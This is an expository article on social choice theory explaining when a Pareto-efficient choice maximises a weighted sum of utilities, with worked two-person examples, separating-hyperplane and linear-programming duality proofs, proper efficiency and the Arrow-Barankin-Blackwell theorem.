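# Utilitarian representations in social choice: when a Pareto-efficient choice maximises a weighted sum of utilities

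## The question: efficient choices, utilities and weighted sums

Social choice theory is the study of how a group whose members want different things can reach a common decision. Much of it relies on two standards. A choice is Pareto-efficient (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto), or efficient for short, when no available option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. A choice meets the utilitarian standard when it has the highest weighted sum of utilities, which is found by giving each person a number (a utility) for each option, multiplying each number by a weight, and adding the results.

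Checking whether a choice is Pareto-efficient does not require comparing one person's gain with another's loss, whereas maximising a weighted sum of utilities does. Several theorems show that, under certain conditions, an efficient choice also maximises some weighted sum of utilities. Describing the choice in this way gives a utilitarian representation of it. The representation may consist of weights, utility functions or both, depending on what one already knows.

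The connection matters because adding is the part of utilitarianism that its founders defended least. Jeremy Bentham told readers to add up an act's good and bad tendencies across everyone it affects, but he gave no argument for adding in particular, as the philosopher Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare also took adding for granted. Some economists have hoped that efficiency could supply the missing argument. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) mention this use of efficiency in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, and also why the sum needs justification: utilities may only rank options, and comparing them between people is difficult. Hardly anyone objects to efficiency. If it were enough to justify the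 sum, a mild premise would support a contested doctrine, so each theorem's assumptions need close examination.

### People, outcomes and efficiency

A finite group of people faces a set of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Each outcome specifies everything that matters to each person. It can be a public matter, such as which candidate wins, or a division of private goods, such as who gets which flat. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022) covers both in one model. Each person can compare every pair of outcomes, with ties allowed, and the comparisons are consistent, so someone who ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z. A utility function represents this ranking by assigning higher numbers to better outcomes and equal numbers to tied ones.

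Take two people and four outcomes, with these utilities:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4.5 |

Each row is a utility vector, the list of everyone's utilities from one option. Person 1 ranks the four outcomes A, C, D, B, and person 2 ranks them in reverse order, so any switch helps one person and hurts the other. All four outcomes are therefore efficient if the group can choose only among them.

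Echenique and colleagues give two reasons for wanting efficiency. First, refusing a change that would make everyone better off is hard to defend. Second, an inefficient arrangement is unstable, because the people involved have a reason to get together and replace it. Neither reason concerns how the benefits are distributed. A and B are both efficient, although A is the worst of the four for person 2 and B is the worst for person 1.

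By a weaker standard, an option is weakly efficient if no available option is better for everyone. Suppose a fifth outcome gave the vector (10, −1). It is not efficient, because A is just as good for person 1 and better for person 2. But it is weakly efficient, because no outcome on the list gives person 1 more than 10, so none is better for both. Every efficient option is weakly efficient, but this example shows that the reverse is false. Che and colleagues consider weak efficiency the less satisfactory standard for judging outcomes. Theorists keep it mainly because some results about weights hold exactly only when stated in terms of weak efficiency.

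### Lotteries and expected utility

Groups often leave part of a decision to chance, for instance by tossing a coin for something that two people want and cannot share. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, from which one outcome is drawn. A sure outcome counts as the lottery that gives it probability one.

A ranking of outcomes does not settle how somebody ranks lotteries. Person 1 prefers A to C and C to B. That leaves open whether person 1 would rather have C for certain or a fair coin toss between A and B. The usual way to close the gap is to assume expected-utility preferences, also called von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences after the two authors who made them standard. A person has such preferences if some utility function on outcomes ranks all lotteries correctly by its probability-weighted average. For a lottery p that gives outcome x the probability p(x), the average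 is

U(p) = Σ p(x) u(x), summed over all outcomes x,

and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher U.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk set out the four axioms behind this. Completeness and transitivity apply to the ranking of lotteries as well as outcomes. Independence means that mixing the same chance of some third prospect into two lotteries does not change which is better. Continuity excludes infinitely strong preferences. If x is better than y and y is better than z, then a lottery between x and z is better than y when the chance of x is high enough, and worse than y when it is low enough.

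With these, we can build the utility scale from choices, which gives the table's numbers a definite meaning. Person 1 likes A best and B least, so we set A at 10 and B at 0. C's score comes from the lottery between A and B that person 1 finds exactly as good as C for certain. Such a lottery exists mainly because of continuity. It gives A a probability of 70 per cent, so C scores 7. The matching probability for D is 30 per cent, so D scores 3. Person 2's scale has B at the top, with 6, and A at the bottom, with 0. Person 2 finds C as good as a two-thirds chance of B, with A otherwise, so C scores 4. D is as good as a three-quarters chance of B, so it scores 4.5.

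On this scale, the utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. This holds because an outcome can be replaced by an equally good lottery, a step that rests mainly on independence. For example, if person 1 faces a fair coin toss between C and D, we can replace C by its equivalent, a 70 per cent chance of A and B otherwise, and D by a 30 per cent chance of A and B otherwise. Person 1 then has a 50 per cent chance of A and B otherwise, which has a utility of 5, the average of 7 and 3.

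The number given to the bottom outcome and the distance from it to the top outcome were arbitrary choices, which fix the zero and the unit of the scale. Other choices would turn every number u into au + b, where a is positive and b can be any number, much as Fahrenheit relates to Celsius. The two reference outcomes do not have to be the best and worst. If D scores 0 and C scores 1 for person 1, then A scores 1.75 and B scores −0.75, and the gaps keep the same proportions.

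Any other change to the numbers misrepresents some preferences between lotteries. Squaring person 1's numbers gives A 100, C 49, D 9 and B 0, which keeps the ranking of outcomes. But the lottery with a 70 per cent chance of A now averages 70, while C has 49, although person 1 is indifferent between them. Greaves therefore distinguishes a function that merely represents an ordering from one that represents it expectationally, through its averages.

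Because the unit of each person's utility can be chosen freely, the option with the largest sum can depend on the units. If we add up the rows of the table without weights, C wins with 11, ahead of A with 10, D with 7.5 and B with 6. If we multiply person 2's utilities by ten, which changes none of person 2's preferences, B wins with 60, ahead of D with 48, C with 47 and A with 10. A weight of one tenth on person 2's new numbers would restore the old totals. Welfare weights, the numbers that multiply individual utilities before the addition, are therefore meaningful only when the utility scales are also specified.

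### The utility possibility set

We can plot the table on a graph with person 1's utility on the horizontal axis and person 2's on the vertical axis. The options are then the points A (10, 0), B (0, 6), C (7, 4) and D (3, 4.5). The utility possibility set is the set of all utility vectors that the available options can produce. If the group can choose only sure outcomes, the set consists of these four points.

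Lotteries over A and B give the utility vectors on the line segment between them. A fair coin toss gives person 1 an expected utility of 5 and person 2 an expected utility of 3, which is the midpoint. If A has probability p, the vector is (10p, 6(1 − p)), which moves from B to A as p rises from 0 to 1. Lotteries over any other two outcomes also give a line segment, and lotteries over three outcomes fill the triangle between them. This construction assumes that both people evaluate lotteries by expected utility and agree on the probabilities.

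A set with no gaps or dents of this sort is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In symbols, if u and v are in the set, then so is pu + (1 − p)v for every p between zero and one. The utility possibility set is convex when all lotteries over the outcomes are available. It can also be convex without lotteries when a group divides goods that come in any quantity, provided that each person's utility is concave in what they get, so that a bundle halfway between two others gives at least the average of their utilities.

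With lotteries included, the set for the table is the triangle with corners A, B and C. Its upper boundary runs from B to C and then to A. Moving from B to C, person 1 gains 7 and person 2 loses 2. Moving from C to A, person 1 gains 3 and person 2 loses 4, so the boundary bends outward at C. The efficient points are those on these two edges. The coin toss between A and B lies below them, and C is better than the coin toss for both people.

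D lies inside the triangle. A fair coin toss between B and C gives (3.5, 5), which is better for both people than D. So D is efficient among the four sure outcomes but not once the group can also choose lotteries, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Efficiency depends on which options are available, so a claim that a choice is efficient is incomplete unless it specifies them.

Rescaling someone's utilities stretches or shifts the picture, but straight lines stay straight and the same points stay efficient, though the point that maximises the unweighted sum can change. Che and colleagues also include in the set every vector that lies below an attainable one, down to each person's lowest utility level. In the example, this turns the triangle into a four-sided figure with a new corner at (0, 0) and leaves the efficient points the same.

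### Three tasks

The claim that an efficient choice "maximises a weighted sum of utilities" can refer to three tasks, which differ in what is given at the start.

The utility functions, the available options and the chosen option are known. The problem is to find a weight for each person, with none negative and at least one positive, such that no available option has a higher weighted sum of utilities than the chosen one. For C, weights of 1 and 1 work, as the totals above show. Carroll (2010), in *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences*, credits this way of describing an efficient option to the economist Takashi Negishi. Whether it works for every efficient option depends on the shape of the utility possibility set.

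The problem of finding utilities starts with less information: everyone's ranking of the outcomes and one chosen lottery, which may be a sure outcome. The question is whether there are utility functions, one per person, that agree with those rankings and under which the chosen lottery has the highest possible expected sum. For D, we now use only the two rankings from the table. We can give person 1 the utilities 10, 9, 8 and 0 for A, C, D and B, and person 2 the utilities 10, 9, 5 and 0 for B, D, C and A. These utilities agree with both rankings, and the totals are 17 for D, 14 for C, and 10 each for A and B. D therefore has the highest sum, even though a coin toss between B and C is better for both people on the table's own numbers.

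The two results do not conflict. Carroll describes a planner who knows that people have expected-utility preferences but has seen only their rankings of outcomes. For that planner, a positive answer means that the rankings are consistent with D being efficient. It is not evidence that the invented utilities are anyone's real ones. Separate weights are also unnecessary here, because multiplying a utility function by a positive weight gives another function with the same ranking. Echenique and colleagues use "utilitarian representation" for the utility functions alone.

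A broader question is whether one set of weights can fit every choice. The starting point is each person's expected-utility preferences and a complete social preference, which is a ranking of all outcomes and lotteries attributed to the group or to a planner. The answer is yes if some weighted sum of expected utilities puts every pair of lotteries in the same order as the social preference does, including pairs far below the top. The economist John Harsanyi gave conditions for this in 1955, in what is now called his aggregation theorem.

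The weights behind one choice need not be weights of this general kind, though people easily confuse the two. A committee might choose from the same four outcomes on two days, picking A on Monday and B on Tuesday. Both picks are efficient, even with lotteries available. Weights of 1 and 0.5 make A the winner, and weights of 1 and 10 make B the winner. But no single pair of weights makes both picks winners, because any weights that give A and B equal sums give C a larger one. The committee has chosen efficiently twice without a consistent view of how much each person counts. Harsanyi's theorem does not supply one, because it assumes a social preference that ranks every lottery by expected utility, and two efficient picks do not amount to such a preference.

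## Finding weights when everyone's utilities are known

A group that knows everyone's utilities and has made a single choice can look for weights that fit that choice alone, which is much easier than finding one set of weights that fits every choice. If the utility possibility set is convex, every efficient point in it maximises a weighted sum of utilities, for some nonnegative weights that are not all zero. Che and colleagues treat this result as well known and cite a graduate textbook for it.

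### Why efficient points have weights

Let there be n people, and let e be an efficient point of the set, giving person 1 the utility e₁, person 2 the utility e₂, and so on. For weights w₁ to wₙ, the weighted sum at a utility vector u is

W(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

We need weights for which no attainable u has a higher W than e has.

The set of improvements consists of all utility vectors, attainable or not, that give every person strictly more than e does. On the graph for two people, it is the quadrant above and to the right of e, without its edges. The set is convex, because any weighted average of two vectors in it also gives everyone more than e does. It contains no attainable point, because e is efficient.

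**The separating plane.** The attainable vectors and the improvements form two convex sets with no point in common. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is a flat surface with one set on each side, though either set may touch it. The surface is a straight line for two people and a plane for three. In general, it consists of all vectors u with W(u) = c, for some number c and some weights that are not all zero. So W(u) ≤ c for every attainable u, and W(v) ≥ c for every improvement v.

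**The plane passes through e.** Since e is attainable, W(e) ≤ c. A point that gives everyone ε > 0 more than they get at e is an improvement, so its weighted sum, W(e) + ε(w₁ + … + wₙ), is at least c. This holds however small ε is, so W(e) ≥ c. Therefore W(e) = c, and no attainable point has a higher weighted sum than e.

**No weight is negative.** Suppose person 1 had a negative weight. Take any improvement and keep raising person 1's utility while holding everyone else's fixed. The vector remains an improvement, so its weighted sum should never fall below c. But each unit increase lowers the sum by the same amount, so the sum eventually falls below c, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for anyone else.

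*Multiobjective Linear Programming* (Ehrgott 2007), a set of lecture slides on optimising several objectives at once, illustrates the same relationship with a moving line. For fixed weights, the weighted sum is constant along the line. The line is moved across the set until it only just touches it, and the points of contact maximise the sum. In the theorem, a point on the boundary is given instead, and there is a slope at which the line just touches the set at that point.

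We use convexity only once, to separate the two sets. We also use efficiency only once, for the fact that no attainable point is better for everyone, so the theorem holds for weakly efficient points too.

### From weights back to efficiency

The converse holds when all the weights are strictly positive, and it is easier to prove. Suppose that e maximises such a sum W but is not efficient. Then some attainable v is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Each term of W(v) is at least as large as the matching term of W(e), and at least one is larger, so W(v) > W(e), which contradicts the assumption that e maximises W. The proof does not depend on the shape of the attainable set, so it works for a list of separate outcomes as well as for a convex set.

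If one weight is zero, the step "one is larger" can fail, because the only person who gains may be the one with zero weight. For instance, weights of 1 and 0 give both A and the inefficient outcome with utilities (10, −1) a weighted sum of 10, the highest available.

A choice that maximises a weighted sum is still weakly efficient when some of the weights are zero, provided the rest are positive. An option that was better for everyone would have a higher sum, because at least one person has a positive weight. On a convex set, the weakly efficient points are exactly those that maximise a sum with non-negative weights, not all zero. Che and colleagues report that the economist Menahem Yaari adopted weak efficiency in 1981 to get this exact match.

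A zero weight can lead to an inefficient choice only when options tie for the highest weighted sum. If a single option maximises the sum, it is efficient, because any other option at least as good for everyone would have at least as high a sum and so would also be a maximiser. For instance, without the (10, −1) outcome, weights of 1 and 0 select only A, which is efficient.

### The weights for the four outcomes

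The four outcomes of the running example are A (10, 0), B (0, 6), C (7, 4) and D (3, 4.5). Only the ratio of the two weights matters, since doubling both doubles every sum.

C's weighted sum is at least as high as A's when 7w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 10w₁, that is, when w₁/w₂ ≤ 4/3. It is at least as high as B's when 7w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 6w₂, that is, when w₁/w₂ ≥ 2/7. D adds no restriction, because C has a higher sum than D whenever the ratio is above 1/8. Lotteries add none either, because a lottery's weighted sum is the average of its outcomes' sums and so cannot exceed the highest of them.

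| Ratio w₁/w₂ | Options with the highest weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Below 2/7 | B |
| 2/7 | B, C and every lottery between them |
| Between 2/7 and 4/3 | C |
| 4/3 | C, A and every lottery between them |
| Above 4/3, or w₂ = 0 | A |

C therefore maximises the weighted sum for a wide range of weights, so an observer who sees the group choose C learns little about how it values one person's utility against the other's. The observer learns more if the group chooses the half-half lottery between A and C. The lottery gives utilities of (8.5, 2), and its weighted sum lies halfway between those of A and C. If those two sums differed, the larger would exceed the lottery's, and the lottery would not maximise the weighted sum. They must therefore be equal, so 10w₁ = 7w₁ + 4w₂, which gives w₁/w₂ = 4/3. With weights of 4 and 3, A, C and the lottery all score 40, while D scores 25.5 and B scores 18.

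C is a corner of the triangle on the graph, so a line that touches the triangle only at C can tilt a little without cutting into it. The lottery lies in the middle of an edge, so a line that touches the triangle there without cutting into it has to run along that edge. With weights of 4 for person 1 and 3 for person 2, person 1's gain of 3 from C to A cancels person 2's loss of 4. Ehrgott notes that in more dimensions, the direction perpendicular to a flat face of the boundary can serve as the weights for the points on that face.

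These ratios depend on the units in the table, so C's fit with equal weights is not evidence that the group treats the two people equally.

### Why D has no weights

D is efficient among the four sure outcomes, but it never appears in the table of winners. Its weighted sum is at least as large as B's only if 3w₁ + 4.5w₂ ≥ 6w₂, so w₁ must be at least half of w₂. It is at least as large as C's only if 3w₁ + 4.5w₂ ≥ 7w₁ + 4w₂, so w₁ can be at most an eighth of w₂. With non-negative weights, both conditions hold only if both weights are zero.

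A quicker argument starts from the coin toss between B and C, worth (3.5, 5). Both people prefer the toss to D, so its weighted sum is higher than D's under any weights the theorem allows. That sum is the average of B's and C's sums, so at least one of them must also be higher than D's. The argument works even if nobody is willing or able to toss the coin.

If the group can choose only sure outcomes, the proof of the theorem fails at the step that draws the separating line. The improvements on D still form a quadrant, and none of the four points is in it. But four separate points are not a convex set, so the separation theorem does not apply. Any line through D that keeps the whole quadrant on one side leaves B or C on that side too.

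Allowing lotteries makes the set convex, so the theorem holds again. D still maximises no weighted sum, but it is no longer efficient, so the theorem does not have to cover it. Randomisation restores the match between efficiency and weighted sums by making options like D inefficient.

*An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017), a paper on optimisation, states the condition as a theorem for any list of options. If an option is still efficient after we add all mixtures of the options to the list, it has non-negative weights under which no option on the original list has a higher weighted sum of utilities. Even a group that never randomises can check whether a sure choice has such weights by asking whether a hypothetical lottery over the options would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

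A group that refuses to use lotteries may have good reasons for choosing D, and it can still describe D as optimal in a different way. Among the sure outcomes that give person 2 at least 4.5, D gives person 1 the most. Researchers in multi-objective optimisation often maximise one objective like this while setting minimum levels for the others, because the method can find efficient options that no weighted sum selects. D's lack of weights therefore doesn't imply that choosing D is irrational, unless the group could have had the lottery and both people judge lotteries by expected utility.

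### A linear programme that finds the weights

With two people and four outcomes, we can read the weights off a graph. For larger problems, we can test a lottery over finitely many outcomes with a linear programme, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The test either finds a better lottery or produces weights for the original one. Standard software solves such programmes quickly.

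Let the lottery under test have the utility vector e. The programme searches over all lotteries p and over one extra number sᵢ for each person, called the slack, which is the amount by which p exceeds the target for that person:

maximise s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

subject to Σ p(x)uᵢ(x) = eᵢ + sᵢ for every person i,

with the probabilities p(x) adding up to 1 and no probability or slack below zero.

The constraints admit only lotteries that are at least as good as the target for everyone. The target itself meets them with zero slack, so the maximum total slack is never negative. If the maximum is positive, the solution is a lottery that is better than the target for at least one person and worse for nobody. If it is zero, no such lottery exists, so the target is efficient.

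*Pareto-Optimality, Efficiency Analysis and Empirical Production Functions* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1983) uses this test to compare organisational units that turn inputs into outputs, and credits it to an earlier book by Charnes and Cooper. Mixtures of observed units replace lotteries, and inputs are treated as quantities to reduce. When a unit fails the test, the solution also identifies efficient units to compare it with and shows how much it could improve.

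The programme does the same for D. The highest total slack is 2.25, achieved by a lottery that picks C with probability three quarters and B with probability one quarter. This lottery gives utilities of (5.25, 4.5), so person 1 gains 2.25 over D and person 2 loses nothing. The coin toss between B and C also beats D, but its total slack is 1.

The weights come from the dual, a second linear programme that belongs to every linear programme. The dual has one variable for each constraint of the original. Here that means one variable wᵢ for each person's target and one, M, for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1:

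minimise M − W(e)

subject to M ≥ W(u(x)) for every outcome x, and wᵢ ≥ 1 for every person i,

where u(x) is the utility vector of outcome x. At the best solution, M is the highest weighted sum that any outcome has. The dual therefore looks for the weights, all at least 1, that leave the target as little as possible below the top.

This shortfall is never smaller than the total slack. If a lottery exceeds the target by the slacks s₁ to sₙ, its weighted sum exceeds the target's by w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, which is at least s₁ + … + sₙ because every weight is at least 1. No lottery has a weighted sum above M, so the shortfall is at least this large. The duality theorem of linear programming gives the harder result that the smallest shortfall equals the largest total slack.

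If the tested lottery is efficient, the largest total slack is zero, so the smallest shortfall is zero too. Some weights, all at least 1, then give the lottery the highest weighted sum available. The lower limit of 1 excludes nothing important, since we can scale any strictly positive weights so that the smallest is 1.

When there are finitely many outcomes and all lotteries over them are available, every efficient lottery maximises a weighted sum of utilities with strictly positive weights for everyone, which is a stronger conclusion than the separating plane gave. The converse is easy, so a lottery is efficient exactly when it maximises such a sum, as Carroll and Ehrgott also state for problems of this kind. Che and colleagues use geometry to reach the result for every utility possibility set that is a polyhedron, meaning a convex set bounded by finitely many flat faces. With infinitely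 many outcomes, the boundary can curve, and then some efficient points maximise only weighted sums that give someone zero weight.

Three tests on the example show what the dual returns:

| Lottery under test | Largest total slack | Weights from the dual | Highest sum M | Sum of the tested lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half C | 0 | 4/3 and 1 | 13.33 | 13.33 |
| C for certain | 0 | 1 and 1, among others | 11 | 11 |
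| D for certain | 2.25 | 1 and 3.5 | 21 | 18.75 |

For C, any weights whose ratio is in the range from 2/7 to 4/3 solve the dual, provided that both are at least 1, and which of them the software reports depends only on its method. Charnes and colleagues have the same problem when they look for exchange rates between inputs and outputs. There is no single rate at a corner of the boundary, so they run the test at the average of the efficient points on a face, where the ratio of two dual variables gives the rate for the whole face.

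The slack test for efficiency also works without lotteries. *An exact method for optimizing two linear fractional functions over the efficient set* (2020) applies it to problems whose solutions must be whole numbers. In our example, this means requiring each probability to be 0 or 1. D then passes, because no other sure outcome gives person 1 at least 3 and person 2 at least 4.5. But the duality theorem does not extend to whole-number problems, so passing the test no longer produces weights, and no suitable weights exist for D.

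### One agent with several values

The proof does not require the utilities to belong to different people. *A fungibility theorem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that credits an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong, applies it to one person with several values, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare, the total welfare of everyone, and the survival of civilisation. Each value assigns a number to every possible history of the world. When only one value is at stake, the person wants to maximise its expected level, but they have not decided how to trade one value off against another.

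The options are policies, which are plans for the rest of the person's life that specify what to do, or the probability of each action, after every possible sequence of observations. Each policy has an expected level of each value. The set of these combinations of expected levels is convex, because choosing between two policies at random today is itself a policy. By the theorem, any efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the expected levels, with non-negative weights. So if someone's policy maximises no such sum, another policy would do better on at least one value and no worse on the rest.

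The post presents this as a reason to adopt a weighted sum even if one's preferences are not already consistent. The usual argument for maximising expected utility starts from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and someone who violates them may not care. This argument requires only that the person want more of each value. The ratio of two weights is then the exchange rate between two values, such as the amount of money an hour of the person's time is worth. However, the argument still relies partly on expected utility, because it assumes that expectation is the right way to assess each value separately.

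*Proof of fungibility theorem* (Nisan, 2013) proves the theorem by approximating the two sets from inside, separating each pair of approximations with a plane, and taking the limit of these planes. Nisan notes that the list of values must be finite and that the theorem does not guarantee that an efficient policy exists, although one does if the set of attainable values is closed and bounded.

The practical advice in the post is stronger than the theorem supports. According to the post, a person with an inefficient policy can get more of everything by maximising a suitable weighted sum. Take the triangle of the running example, with two values in place of two people, and suppose the current policy yields (8, 2). Some policies are better on both values, such as the one worth (8.2, 2.4) on the edge between C and A. That policy maximises the weighted sum only if the weights are in the ratio 4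 to 3, and A and C then have equally high sums. But A lowers the second value to 0, and C lowers the first to 7. Maximising with any other weights also lowers one of the values. To get more of both, the person has to know which of the tied policies to choose, and the weighted sum does not determine that.

Commenters on the post also objected that a procedure may choose efficiently from every set of options but need different weights for different sets, in which case no single weighted sum reproduces it. One reply was that the person should judge the efficiency of whole policies, given probabilities for the sets of options that might come up.

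The committee that picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday shows why this reply is strong. If each member's utility for the two days is the sum of the daily utilities, the committee's picks yield (10, 6), while C on both days would yield (14, 8). The two picks therefore make an inefficient plan, even though each is efficient on its day. An efficient two-day plan would maximise one weighted sum, with the same weights on both days.

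The reply works only for someone who settles the plan in advance and has definite beliefs about the choices they will face. The critics answered that different beliefs can lead to different weights, so the procedure still does not correspond to any single weighted sum when used as a rule for whatever options turn up. The post's addendum concedes that which weights look attractive depends on the person's beliefs, and that it is unclear whether to use present or earlier beliefs.

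One commenter also questioned whether the weights help anyone choose. Suppose two people settle their joint choice by a bargaining rule that always picks an efficient point. They must apply the rule before they can find the weights, because the weights come from the slope of the boundary at the point the rule selects. Maximising the weighted sum then only gives them the choice they have already made.

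## Efficient outcomes that positive weights cannot reach

For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, a choice is efficient exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of utilities with positive weights. When the boundary of the utility possibility set is curved, as it can be when a group shares divisible goods, an efficient choice may not maximise any such sum.

### A quarter disc

One convex set of utility pairs consists of the points of the disc of radius 1 around (0, 0) at which neither person has negative utility, together with every point that lies below them, to their left, or both. Its efficient points form the arc from (0, 1) to (1, 0), including both ends. The point (1, 0) is efficient because person 1 cannot get more than 1, and when person 1 gets 1, person 2 cannot get more than 0.

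If both weights are positive, the weighted sum is highest where the arc meets the ray from (0, 0) through (w₁, w₂). The sum there is √(w₁² + w₂²), while the sum at (1, 0) is only w₁. So the efficient point (1, 0) maximises a weighted sum only if w₂ is zero. But weights of 1 and 0 give the same sum to every point directly below (1, 0), including inefficient points such as (1, −1), which is worse for person 2 and no better for person 1.

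Positive weights cannot select (1, 0) because, for a small step along the arc from that point, person 2 gains far more utility than person 1 loses. If person 2's utility rises from 0 to 0.1, person 1 loses about 0.005, so the gain is about 20 times the loss. The ratio is about 200 for a rise to 0.01 and 2,000 for a rise to 0.001. So however small person 2's positive weight is, some small step away from (1, 0) raises the weighted sum.

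The operations researcher Arthur Geoffrion used this kind of trade-off to define a stricter form of efficiency. By his definition, which *Proper efficiency and cone efficiency* (2017) restates, an efficient point is properly efficient if there is a number K such that, whenever a move away from the point benefits somebody, the gain is at most K times somebody else's loss. Any point that maximises a sum with positive weights is properly efficient. A move away from it cannot raise the sum, so the weighted losses must be at least as large as the weighted gain. With n people, at least one loser bears 1/(n − 1) or more of those losses, so K can be n − 1 times the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. If the set is convex, every properly efficient point also maximises some sum with positive weights. The point (1, 0) is not properly efficient, because no K is large enough there.

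Simple division problems have the same feature. Che and colleagues describe two people dividing two goods, with one unit of each available. Person 1's utility is the amount they get of the first good. Person 2's utility is the square root of their amount of the first good plus their amount of the second. Giving person 1 all of the first good and person 2 all of the second is efficient and yields utilities of (1, 1). But if person 1 gave person 2 a ten-thousandth of the first good, person 2 would gain 0.01, a hundred times what person 1 lost, and the ratio grows without limit as the transfer shrinks. The original division therefore maximises a weighted sum only with weights of 1 for person 1 and 0 for person 2, and with those weights, throwing the second good away would give the same sum.

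### Limits of positive weights

If person 1's weight is fixed at 1 and person 2's positive weight shrinks towards zero, the selected point approaches (1, 0). Weights of 1 and 0.1 select roughly (0.995, 0.0995), and weights of 1 and 0.01 select roughly (0.99995, 0.01).

Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that every efficient point of a closed and bounded convex set is a limit of points that maximise positively weighted sums of utilities. Bitran and Magnanti (1977), in *The Structure of Admissible Points with Respect to Cone Dominance*, extended the result to unbounded closed convex sets, such as the extended quarter disc.

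The original proof used John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which is about games between two players with opposed interests. Let e be the efficient point. The first player picks a point u in the set to make W(u) − W(e) large, and the second picks the weights to make it small. The weights must add up to 1, and each must be at least some small number ε > 0. By the minimax theorem, there is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by deviating. The point in this pair, u*, maximises a sum with positive weights, since otherwise the first player would deviate.

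The first player could have picked e and got a difference of zero, so W(u*) is at least W(e) under the chosen weights. The second player chose those weights to make the difference as small as possible, so the same is true under all permitted weights. As ε shrinks to zero, some sequence of the points u* converges to a point in the set, because the set is closed and bounded. Under any non-negative weights, including those that count only one person, the weighted sum at this limit is at least as high as at e. The limit is therefore at least as good as e for everyone, and since e is efficient, it must equal e.

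This gives a chain in which each group of points contains the one before it:

| Points | In the quarter disc |
|---|---|
| Maximisers of a sum with positive weights | The arc without its ends |
| Efficient points | The arc with its ends |
| Limits of positive-weight maximisers | The arc with its ends |
| Maximisers of a sum with non-negative weights | The arc, the vertical line down from (1, 0) and the horizontal line left from (0, 1) |

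The last step of the chain holds because, if we scale the weights to add up to 1, a subsequence of them converges. The limiting weights are non-negative, and the limiting point maximises the sum of utilities with those weights.

With two people, the second and third groups are always the same. Suppose a limit of positive-weight maximisers were inefficient. The limiting weights would then be zero for one person, say person 2, so the limit would give person 1 the highest utility available. Some other point v would give person 1 the same utility and person 2 more. Every point in the sequence is efficient and gives person 1 no more than v does, so it must give person 2 at least as much as v does. The sequence therefore cannot converge to a limit that gives person 2 less than v does, which is a contradiction.

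With three people, a limit can be inefficient. The standard example is a "tilted cone", which Che and colleagues adapt from Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell and from Bitran and Magnanti. Its base is a piece of the unit disc, and person 3's utility is zero throughout the base. The edge of the base is an arc from K = (0, 1, 0) to, say, S = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The tip is V = (0, 1, 1), directly above K. The set consists of all mixtures of the tip and points in the base.

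The point (0.6, 0.8, 0) on the arc maximises the sum with weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. Its sum is 1, while V's is 0.9. Closer to K, the point (0.28, 0.96, 0) maximises the sum with weights 0.28, 0.96 and 0.02. Its sum is again 1, while V's is 0.98. Every point of the arc except K maximises the sum for some positive weights, and these points approach K. But K itself is inefficient, because V is just as good for persons 1 and 2 and better for person 3. In the limit, the weights on persons 1 and 3 are zero, so K and V have the same sum.

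The theorem also depends on judging efficiency by everyone's utility. Bitran and Magnanti consider a similar cone with a full disc as its base, but ignore person 3's utility. Every point on the line from K to V is then efficient, since each gives the first two people utilities (0, 1). Positive weights for those two people select only points on the arc, and no sequence of such points converges to a point on the line above K.

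Peleg (1972), in *Topological properties of the efficient point set*, gave a new proof of the theorem and used it to show that the efficient points of a closed convex set form a single piece that can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself. With infinitely many utilities, however, the theorem can fail. Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024), in *ABB Theorems*, constructed a convex set of infinite lists of numbers with an efficient point that maximises no weighted sum with strictly positive weights and has no other efficient points near it, so points that do maximise such sums cannot approximate it.

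### Maximising in rounds

The chain places the efficient utility vectors between two sets but does not describe them exactly. Che, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *“Near” Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima*, describe them exactly for every closed convex set of utility vectors. The group maximises a weighted sum in which some people may have zero weight, and keeps every vector that attains the maximum. It then maximises a second weighted sum over those vectors, and so on. Each round gives positive weight to everyone who had it in the round before and to at least one more person. The last round gives positive weight to everyone, so n people need at most n rounds. A utility vector is efficient exactly when it survives all the rounds for some such sequence of weights.

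Two rounds are enough for (1, 0). The first uses weights of 1 and 0 and keeps (1, 0) and the points directly below it. The second uses weights of 1 and 1 and keeps only (1, 0), because its sum is 1 and the points below it have smaller sums, such as 0 for (1, −1).

The survivors are efficient for much the same reason as the maximisers of a single sum with positive weights. An outcome that was better for someone and worse for nobody would also reach the last round, and its sum there would be higher than theirs.

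In this example, the second round could also have counted person 2 alone, which would make the procedure a serial dictatorship, where people choose in turn from what earlier choosers have left open. With more people, a procedure that counts a separate group in each round can fail to reach an efficient point. Che and colleagues give a three-person set with an efficient point at (½, ½, −½). The first round must weight persons 1 and 2 equally, which fixes the total of their utilities but not how they share it. Among the survivors near this point, person 3 can gain only if person 1 loses as much. A second round for person 3 alone would therefore eliminate the point, while a second round with weights of 2, 1 and 1 on persons 1, 2 and 3 would keep it.

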